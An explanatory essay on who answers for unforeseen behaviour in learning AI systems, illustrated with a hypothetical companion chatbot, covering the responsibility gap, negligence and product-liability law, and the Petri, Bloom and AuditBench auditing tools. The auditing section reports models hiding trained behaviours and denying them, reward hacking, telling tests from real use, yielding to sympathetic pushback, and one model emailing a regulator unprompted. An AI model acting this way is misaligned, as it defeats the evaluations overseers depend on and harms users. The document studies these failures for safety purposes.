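Tests appear to predict real use better when they contain more of what real people write. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on the conversations from their study, then tried it on new questions. Training raised the correlation between the simulated user's accuracy with a chatbot and people's accuracy from about 0.4 to about 0.64. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold. The people in these studies were paid to work on assigned tasks, so a simulated user that matches them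 well may not match users who have problems of their own.

Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025) proposed a more direct method, which removes the chatbot's last reply from a real conversation and has a new model write a replacement. The user's messages are then real, with spelling mistakes and gaps in detail that simulated users' messages tend not to have.

Li and colleagues found that this method does not remove every artificial trace. Every model that judged the conversations rated those originally written by Claude models as more like real use, even after the researchers had replaced the last nine messages. The method also cannot show how the user would have responded to the new reply. Because it needs conversations with an earlier version, a developer could use it for Bram's second release but not for the first.

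## Who is responsible for behaviour nobody foresaw?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines create a responsibility gap, a situation in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. One of its examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic and keeps adjusting to it. One day the lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer says nobody there could have predicted this, because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The building's manager never gave it a wrong command.

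1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator therefore answers for a machine that works as described, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control.
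4. For some of what such a machine does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias supported the third step by describing how programmers have gradually lost control. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and correct every error in it, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it from outside. If the network also learns by trial and error while in use, making mistakes is a necessary part of how it learns. Matthias imagined a robot dog, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, that discovers it can save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child.

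He thought that some accidents already had no culprit. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because the radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. But he expected such cases to become more common, because he thought people would not give up machines that work well only if they learn.

### Replies to the argument

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They pictured the agent as controlled by a table that the designer can see and the user cannot. If the agent cannot modify its table, the designer is fully responsible for what it does. They concluded that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can modify the whole table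 and appears to learn and to have intentions. One reason to agree is that the designer decided to give the agent this power. Matthias could accept that and still deny that the decision makes the designer responsible for everything that follows.

In their later paper on Tay, Miller and colleagues addressed the requirement of knowledge. They argued that software that learns from the public always has weaknesses like the one Tay's attackers exploited, so its developers should expect surprises. They adapted the legal maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and held that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse either. In their view, developers of such software therefore have a "burden of care" beyond what they owe the users of ordinary software, including more testing, more filtering and a longer wait before releasing the system to the public.

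This reply bases responsibility on an earlier decision, not on control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. In the same way, a company that cannot control its chatbot may be responsible for what the chatbot does because it chose to release it. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) similarly argues, against Matthias, that any responsibility gap would result from people's decisions to deploy machines without knowing how they will behave, not from the machines' complexity.

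Miller and colleagues sometimes go further than the argument allows. Quoting their 2008 paper, they call ignorance of an agent's eventual behaviour an ethical lapse, even if unintentional. But they also say developers of learning software lack this knowledge because of the nature of the software, not through incompetence. It is hard to see how failing to know something unknowable can be a lapse. Any lapse must be in releasing the system anyway or without enough protection. Even that is not always wrong, as the comparison with drug trials suggests.

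In 2011 the same three authors wrote that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They thought the gains from letting agents modify themselves did not justify the enormous risks, especially when developers understand the process poorly. They also thought developers should limit their use of neural networks. Their view challenges Matthias's belief that society cannot do without learning machines. He was thinking of planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis, and his belief is much less plausible for a chatbot that tells sea stories. But even a frozen language model is not boringly predictable, so a developer who followed the proposal strictly could not release Bram even without a memory. Many users also want a storyteller that can surprise them.

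Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, accept more of Matthias's description than these critics do. They consider unforeseen outputs rare but "virtually ineradicable", and they describe a catastrophic error that programmers could have prevented only by keeping the machine out of society. Yet they hold that people are always morally accountable for the effects of AI systems, because such systems, unlike children, are deliberately designed by humans. They leave open which people are accountable, and list lawmakers, manufacturers, individual programmers, consumer groups and insurers as candidates for the task of limiting the losses.

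They do suggest that, for a release to be responsible, the system should ideally fail markedly less often in controlled settings than the average person doing the same task. That comparison is fairly clear for a self-driving car but not for Bram, because no human job consists of being a friend to a million people at once.

### What remains of the gap

More recently, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) defends the idea of a responsibility gap but drops Matthias's claim that the problem is new and insoluble. It argues that "responsibility" covers several things, any of which can be missing while the others remain.

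| Kind of responsibility | What could be missing after Bram harms a user |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to the user why it happened |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens, if a public body was using Bram |
| Active responsibility | People who saw it as their job to prevent the harm, and were able to |

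Matthias wrote about culpability, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that learning can make it harder to assign. But they point out that large organizations had this problem, which political theorists call the problem of many hands, long before AI. Suppose that one company trains the model behind Bram and tests it without a memory. A second company supplies the memory software and tests it with a different model. A third combines the two, relies on both sets of tests, and releases the app. If the combination harms someone, each company has a reasonable excuse, although any of them could have tested it. This could happen even with a system that people are able to understand.

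Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reject the opposite view, that there is nothing to worry about. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compared AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller thought it could accept AI on similar terms if the tolerated level of failure is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but that what counts as reasonable for AI is still in dispute. They add that a standard of technical feasibility would let experts judge their own conduct. In medical negligence, by contrast, courts have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion of what was reasonable.

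Even these defenders of the gap think blame is sometimes fair. They think a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, can be culpable for what it does. They consider it more controversial to blame the technology's developers, who have less say in such decisions. On this point they differ little from Miller and colleagues, since both sides would blame a person who knew a system was unpredictable, had the power to hold it back, and released it without adequate protection.

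### How much does someone have to foresee?

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as foreseeing. Matthias requires knowledge of the particular facts. He does not think it is enough for a manufacturer to predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, for example by knowing that 97% of the company's lifts perform almost perfectly, because a statistic does not guarantee that a given lift will work. Miller and colleagues require only that developers expect some surprises.

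Neither foresight of the particular act nor foresight that something will go wrong works well as the only standard for responsibility. Under the first, a man who fires a gun into a crowd could excuse himself by saying he had no idea whom he would hit. Under the second, every car manufacturer would be to blame for every crash, since they all know that people will die on the roads.

A developer's responsibility depends on whether they foresaw, or should have foreseen, enough to know which precautions to take. Bram, for example, developed a habit of scolding a man with an eating disorder about missed meals, which grew out of four months of stored notes. Before release, the developers could have known that Bram would upset some users in some way, which was reason enough to provide a button that stops a scene, a person who answers complaints, and a quick way to switch the feature off. They could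 also have known that notes about illness might distort later replies, which was a reason to keep health out of the notes or to test Bram with invented medical histories. They could not have known that Bram would scold this man about lunch, but knowing this would hardly have changed what they needed to do.

If the developers skipped any of these precautions that would probably have prevented the scolding, it seems fair to blame them for it, even though they never imagined it. If they took every reasonable precaution and Bram scolded the man anyway, blaming them seems unfair. That leaves a gap in culpability, though a narrower one than Matthias described. The man may still be owed an explanation, an apology or money. Nyholm and Lang propose that in health care, where opaque AI systems help with diagnosis, the people involved should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for outcomes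 they are not strictly to blame for. Developers could make the same commitment, and users would have more reason to trust it if it came before anything went wrong.

### Foreseeability in the law of negligence

Courts had to decide who is responsible for unforeseen harm long before there were learning machines. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them harm. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen, though in English and Scottish law the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would come about.

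The standard illustration is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The judges found the defendant liable because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could reasonably have expected an explosion.

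A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the English Court of Appeal reached a different result. A factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. After a minute or two, a chemical reaction nobody had known about made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The employer could have foreseen that a falling cover might splash someone, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and found the employer not liable. The victims in both cases suffered burns, so the outcome depended on how broadly the judges described the danger.

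A lawsuit about a chatbot could depend on the same choice of how broadly to describe the harm. Bram, imitating a woman's late father, blamed her for his death. That could be described as "a hostile reply to a grieving user", which a developer should expect, or as "false blame from an imitated parent", which perhaps nobody had considered. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the American legal scholar Ryan Calo, who warned that the law's usual assumptions about intention, knowledge and foreseeability may not fit systems with emergent behaviour. His warning is more persuasive for narrow descriptions of the harm than for broad ones. By 2026, a developer can hardly claim that flattery, abuse or the encouragement of delusions is an unknown kind of danger in a chatbot.

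Foreseeability also affects how much care is reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that Bram causes serious distress in one conversation in 100,000, that a court would value the harm at $500 each time, and that the app has 10 million conversations a day. The expected loss is

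10,000,000 × 0.00001 × $500 = $50,000 a day

A filter that halves the risk prevents $25,000 of harm a day. If it costs $5,000 a day to run, leaving it out would be careless. The calculation uses only a rate and a typical loss, the kind of statistical knowledge that Matthias considered useless. Courts and developers seldom have such exact figures. But a company would not be entitled to treat *P* as zero even if its tests had found no problems.

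### Developer, deploying company and user

Often one company trains a model and another offers it to the public, as with AI Dungeon and Fortnite's Darth Vader. Miller and colleagues assign shared responsibility to everyone who designs, buys, trains or deploys an agent. Each party's share should depend on what it could have known and changed.

The model's developer is best placed to know how the model generally behaves, including how it tends to drift in long conversations. The developer is responsible for testing this and telling its business customers what it finds. The deploying company knows who its users are and chooses the character, the memory, the age limit and whether a conversation may continue for six hours. If Bram's model is safe for adults but the deploying company markets it to children, that company deserves most of the blame. When the fault is in the model, as when OpenAI's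 model had learned from unsafe data, the deploying company cannot fix it alone, but it can stop using the model.

Technology and Society describes a similar division of duties for a hospital telemedicine robot. The engineers must test it adequately, the hospital must train its operators, and the hospital's buyers must check that it fits the way the hospital works. The article recommends settling these duties early in a system's development, because later there may be no good way to assign them. In the example with three companies, a contract that said who would test the combined system might have closed the gap.

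Users who provoke a system share the blame if they meant to cause harm and understood what they were doing. The people who taught Tay racist messages wanted others to read them, so they were at fault. Microsoft was also at fault, because a company that lets anonymous strangers teach its chatbot should expect some of them to be malicious, and the attackers' blame does not reduce its own.

Many users contribute to bad behaviour without provoking it. The man whose brother worked on a ferry supplied everything Bram wrote in its notes, but could not have known what the notes would lead to. He is no more responsible for the story Bram told him during the storm than a patient is for a doctor misreading his symptoms.

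### The European Union's new rules

Under product liability, unlike negligence, the injured person usually does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends this kind of liability to software, including software that a company supplies for free. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

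Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to writing the position of Miller and colleagues into law.

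One defence lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Bram's developers could say that Bram was harmless on release and became cruel later. But the defence is not available if the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update that is still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply updates has that control. That would include the manufacturers of almost every online chatbot. Courts may still have to decide whether notes derived from a user's own messages count as part of the software.

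Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Developers who did not know about a defect would still have to argue that no available method could have exposed it, which is difficult when researchers have published experiments on the same kind of behaviour. The directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, so a chatbot's developer has to keep up with research after release.

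The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which could make a claim hopeless if the model is opaque. A court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the injured person has shown them to be likely. The company can then try to disprove them.

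When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to settle the shares among themselves. The problem of many hands therefore no longer falls on the victim. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the company owes, but the injured person's own fault may. The directive does not allow a company to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, including through its terms of service.

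Many ethically questionable encounters fall outside these rules. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognized. A user who develops a depressive illness after months of abuse from Bram might have a claim. Karim, who was disgusted by a story about a tortured cabin boy, would have none, and neither would someone whose friend was talked out of apologizing by a flattering chatbot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn more generally that liability rules alone cannot close the gap, because compensation neither identifies who did wrong nor makes engineers feel that prevention is their job.

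The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

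National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland is keeping its long-standing rule that manufacturers cannot defend themselves by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany allows that defence except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. A user harmed by a chatbot could therefore win a claim in Finland that would fail in Germany.

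### Two lawsuits in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, so foreseeability matters even when the claimant does not have to prove negligence. The claimant also has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

This was an issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with one of them, and that its makers had released the app without adequate protection for children. The defendants, who included Google, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the constitution protects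 a chatbot's words as speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. When deciding whether claims can proceed, a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the decision did not establish what had happened. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, but they did not make the terms public. No court has decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

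Foreseeability is more directly in dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide that April, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release at the expense of safety. OpenAI denied responsibility. In its formal answer that November, it argued that the harm resulted at least partly from misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and noted that its terms forbid people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent.

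It would be hard to argue that nobody could foresee a teenager using ChatGPT without permission, or a user in despair writing to it about suicide. It is less clear whether OpenAI should have foreseen that its safeguards would fail over months of conversation. When the lawsuit began, the company said publicly that the safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. That statement came four months after Adam's death and does not show what OpenAI knew before he died. But Microsoft had reported trouble with long conversations in February 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so this general kind of failure was already publicly known.

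## What reduces the risk besides testing before release?

The prospect of liability gives a company a reason to find unforeseen behaviour early, but test conversations that resemble ordinary use are a slow way to find it. If Bram fails in one conversation in 100,000, a tester who samples conversations at random will need 100,000 on average to see one failure. But if the failures happen mostly when a bereaved user asks Bram to speak as someone who has died, and one such request in ten goes wrong, a tester who tries that kind of request will see a failure after about ten conversations.

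### Searching for failures with other models

In automated auditing, language models search for unanticipated behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. An auditor model plays the user and makes up everything else the tested model would see, including the results of any tools it uses. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. In one seed, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip. The auditor is meant to make the patient seem possibly paranoid without saying anything clearly implausible.

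The auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different message. If Bram declined to speak as a woman's late father, the auditor could go back, describe the father's ship in loving detail and ask again. A user usually gets only one attempt, but among a million users some will happen to use the more effective wording first.

Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 seeds on 14 leading models. Petri now comes with more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. The model that judges the results may still be biased, however. In Anthropic's first tests, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models better scores than the other judges did.

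Petri's scores depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour, so they are not failure rates, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring one behaviour in more depth. The researcher describes the behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Bloom's models then work out what it would look like, write many scenarios that might produce it, act them out and score the results. The main figure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Because the scenarios are designed to cause trouble, a developer can't multiply this share by the number of daily conversations to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

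### How much do the auditors find?

Researchers can check an auditor by hiding a known behaviour in a model. Gupta and colleagues gave models ten different quirks through their system prompts, and the auditor Bloom distinguished the quirky models from the ordinary ones for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, also ranked 40 transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes in earlier transcripts, which probably helped.

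A test's results can depend on which auditor is used. One quirk made the model increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on, a simple form of drift. The quirky model scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one with most auditors, but only about 1 point higher with GPT-5. A developer who used GPT-5 alone might have concluded that there was hardly any drift.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to admit to it. A language model acting as an investigator questioned each one and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

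| What the investigator could use | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

Petri's results lowered the investigator's average success rate but helped it identify some behaviours. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. It identified a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's standard seeds mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and were not meant to cover everything. For a companion chatbot, the improvement on deference matters more than the lower average.

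Even the best tool failed in 42% of runs. Its success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. It succeeded in 82.6% of runs on models that had learned from written descriptions, even after the most thorough training against confession. The same training removed most of the tool's advantage over ordinary chat when the models had learned from example conversations. Bram has had no such training, so its faults might be easier to find, but its developers would have nobody to tell them which of ten guesses was right.

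### Where automated audits mislead

A low score can mean that the auditor did a poor job. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking by coding agents and varied only what the auditor could read beforehand. When they gave the auditor the code of a real program to make its scenarios more lifelike, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination of auditor and tested model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. When they gave it records of how the tested model had behaved on a related test, the score rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of that test was enough to produce most of the rise. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy.

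Audits also look artificial. Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real people and used the word "curious" 233 times as often, which could reveal that the conversation was a test. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* introduced more realistic seed scenarios and a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But making temptations look less like tests also made them easier to overlook, and some models missed them.

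To measure realism, researchers can show a model one audit and one real conversation and ask which looks more real. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found that ordinary Petri audits were picked between 1% and 14% of the time with four recent models. They then had the auditor draft several versions of each message, while a copy of the tested model criticized the drafts and chose the most realistic. With this change, the audits were picked between 6% and 26% of the time. The extra work used about as much compute as letting an audit run for 235 turns instead of 30.

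More realistic audits found different faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused many obviously harmful requests, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work, sometimes after noticing the problem in its own reasoning. Two Claude models also gave way after a sympathetic user pushed back just once, as users of a companion chatbot might do regularly. GPT-5.5, by contrast, had taken drastic steps in the more contrived audits, such as emailing a regulator, and behaved better in more ordinary situations. An artificial test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

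Companion chatbots have benefited least from this work. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, and raised the share of coding audits that passed as real from 4.6% to 32.8%. They did not achieve a similar improvement for ordinary chat.

People also have to supply most of the ideas for test scenarios. Anthropic says current models are good at varying a seed but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. If a team never thought of bereaved users, the auditor is unlikely to generate a scenario about them. An audit of 30 turns also will not reproduce four months of Bram's notes unless the researcher puts such notes into its context.

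### Limiting what the agent can learn

A developer can also limit the ways unwanted behaviour can develop. The strictest limit is to freeze the weights, so that everyone uses the same model and test results stay relevant until the next release. But the model can't improve from use between releases, and its behaviour can still change with its context.

If a system learns from the public, Miller and colleagues recommend controlling what it learns from. They think Microsoft should have chosen the conversations that reached Tay, used volunteers, and changed one thing at a time while recording how Tay responded. They also suggest that Tay might have avoided some bad lessons if it could have judged how credible the people writing to it were. Such control slows learning and limits it to a narrower group. Filtering users' feedback is less restrictive, but it can move a problem elsewhere, as it did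 with Williams and colleagues' booking agent.

An agent's memory also needs limits. In Bram's ten sessions with the man whose brother worked on a ferry, the most harmful notes were Bram's own conclusions, such as "Tell dark stories when he cannot sleep". The fact that his brother worked on a ferry was harmless by itself. A developer could let Bram record only what a user has said, or have it ask the user before turning a guess into a habit. Bram would then be slower to learn preferences that people rarely state, such as wanting shorter replies late at night.

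Letting users read and delete the notes helps if they check them. The man would probably have objected to a note saying that dark humour was welcome in any conversation. But someone with a delusion might approve every note that supports it, and a user who enjoys flattery has little reason to delete the note that produces it.

Clearing the context, as Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations did, does little harm to a search engine, but a companion that forgot a user's name every evening would lose much of its value. One compromise is to have notes expire. If Bram deleted each note after 30 days, its memory in the tenth month would be much like its memory in the second. The developers would then need about 3 million clean tests for the first month and 3 million for all the later ones, instead of 36 million, to show that the failure rate is below one in a million in every month of the first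 year. This assumes that users themselves do not change much. The drawback is that Bram would no longer remember in December what someone told it in June.

### Releasing to a few people first

Some failures will get past every test, and a gradual release limits how many people encounter them. If Bram's new version fails in one conversation in 100,000 and the app has 10 million conversations a day, releasing it to everyone at once would lead to about 100 failures a day.

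Release to 1%: 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 failure a day

Full release: 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 failures a day

If the team needs three days to notice a problem and withdraw the version, about 3 conversations go wrong instead of 300.

The team should decide in advance how many failures will trigger a withdrawal, because a bad result is easy to explain away once a launch is under way. Suppose the team accepts one failure in 100,000 and withdraws the version after any day with four or more failures. If failures are independent, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of reaching that limit.

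| Situation during the 1% release | Failures noticed per day, on average | Chance of withdrawal each day |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is acceptable | 1 | 2% |
| The rate is five times higher | 5 | 73% |
| The rate is five times higher, but staff notice only half the failures | 2.5 | 24% |

Over 30 days, the rule would wrongly withdraw an acceptable version about 44% of the time. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but leave a bad version in use for longer.

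A threshold works only for failures that somebody counts, and OpenAI did not count flattery in the small trial of its April 2025 update.

Agents with memory need a longer trial. If Bram becomes cruel only after a hundred sessions, a user who talks to it once a day will not see this for more than three months, long after a two-week trial has ended. Choosing 1% of conversations at random would not work either, because the same person could get the new version one day and the old one the next. The developer would have to choose 1% of users and keep them on the new version. If they started three months before everyone else, the agent's notes on them would usually be about three months ahead, and some problems would appear among them first.

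A trial with a small group of users protects the public by exposing that group to more risk. Miller and colleagues would therefore require volunteers and something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. They also want developers to tell users what is not known about the system. But informed volunteers may be more resilient than other users, so a successful trial with them is weaker evidence that the system is safe for people in crisis.

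### Watching the system in use

After release, a developer can examine real conversations without having staff read them all. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a language model summarizes each conversation and omits identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. Clio leaves out very small groups because they could reveal who the users are.

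The same safeguard hides rare failures. If Bram scolds one man about his eating disorder and no other user has a similar experience, the man's conversations will not form a group large enough to appear. Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to see when a system analyses each conversation separately. A developer could link a person's conversations and look for changes over months, but this would produce a detailed record of that person's private life.

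An automatic monitor can look for individual failures, but most of its alarms may be false. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily conversations contain a serious failure, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 ordinary conversations. It would flag about 10,090 conversations a day, and staff would have to read roughly 112 private conversations for each real failure they found. Players of AI Dungeon resented staff reading their private text, even when the filter had flagged it correctly.

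User reports are less intrusive, but they depend on people recognizing that something is wrong. Someone will probably report racist abuse, but users may not report flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the replies that flattered them. According to Help Net Security, people harmed over weeks or months often cannot report it while it is happening. Miller and colleagues consider a web page for reporting problems insufficient for learning software, and note that it was unclear whether Microsoft's staff or the public first noticed Tay's offensive posts.

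Public collections such as the AI Incident Database let developers learn from one another's failures. A team planning a companion chatbot could look up past cases and use each one as a seed for an automated audit. But much of the material comes from news reports, so little-noticed or embarrassing failures are likely to be missing, and the number of entries doesn't measure how often a failure occurs.

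### When a correction hurts

A developer who finds a problem can restore an earlier version of the model, but this does not undo everything. Notes that the faulty version wrote will still influence the restored one unless the developer also removes them. People who have become attached to an AI companion may experience the repair as a loss.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study of such losses by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after two major updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which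 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Mentions of mental health included words such as "depressed" and "suicide", but the researchers had no clinical assessments. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are likely to be unusually heavy users. The study counted posts rather than people, so a few very upset users could have written many of them.

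OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's users had no warning. ChatGPT users may have reacted less strongly because of the warning, or because they were less likely to have lost a romantic partner. De Freitas does not think attachment to an AI is necessarily a problem, since it can give people a sense of security, but he sees a danger in it leaving them vulnerable to a company's decisions.

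These results are a reason to correct problems early, before many people have spent months with the faulty version. They are a poor reason to leave harmful behaviour in place. GPT-5 flattered users less, which may have been good for some of the people who missed the flattery, and a chatbot that encourages suicide needs correcting the same day. For less urgent changes, Bram's developers could tell users what will be different and keep the harmless parts of the character, such as its name and its memories of their families.

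### Rules for systems that change

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one. For example, the maker of a program that reads heart scans could plan to retrain it on new scans and release each version only if its accuracy stays above a set level.

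The European Union's AI Act works similarly for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and some medical devices. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Providers must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. After release, they must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.

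Both sets of rules directly address behaviour that changes after approval, but they handle planned changes better than unexpected ones. A developer can't list unanticipated behaviour in a plan, but can commit to tests that every new version must pass. Most companion chatbots also fall outside these rules because they are neither medical devices nor high-risk systems. According to Help Net Security, the AI Act's provisions on recognizing emotions concern systems that use biometric data, but a character like Bram reads only text.

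California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. These duties continue after every update, but the law does not require anyone to check whether an update, or a year of stored notes, has changed the chatbot's behaviour.

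China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Help Net Security reports that they set emotional boundaries and call on companies to keep users from becoming overdependent on the services or replacing human contact with them. These aims suit harm that builds up over months better than a ban on particular statements would. A draft from December 2025 also required a new safety assessment when new technology significantly changed a service. That would cover a new model, but probably not the gradual effect of one user's notes.

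According to Help Net Security, most of these rules depend on telling users that they are dealing with a machine, and some people still see a chatbot as human after being told. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such notices would also do little against flattery. Stronger rules can have the same drawback as other corrections. Shortly before China's rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that ByteDance and Alibaba would switch off characters their users had created.
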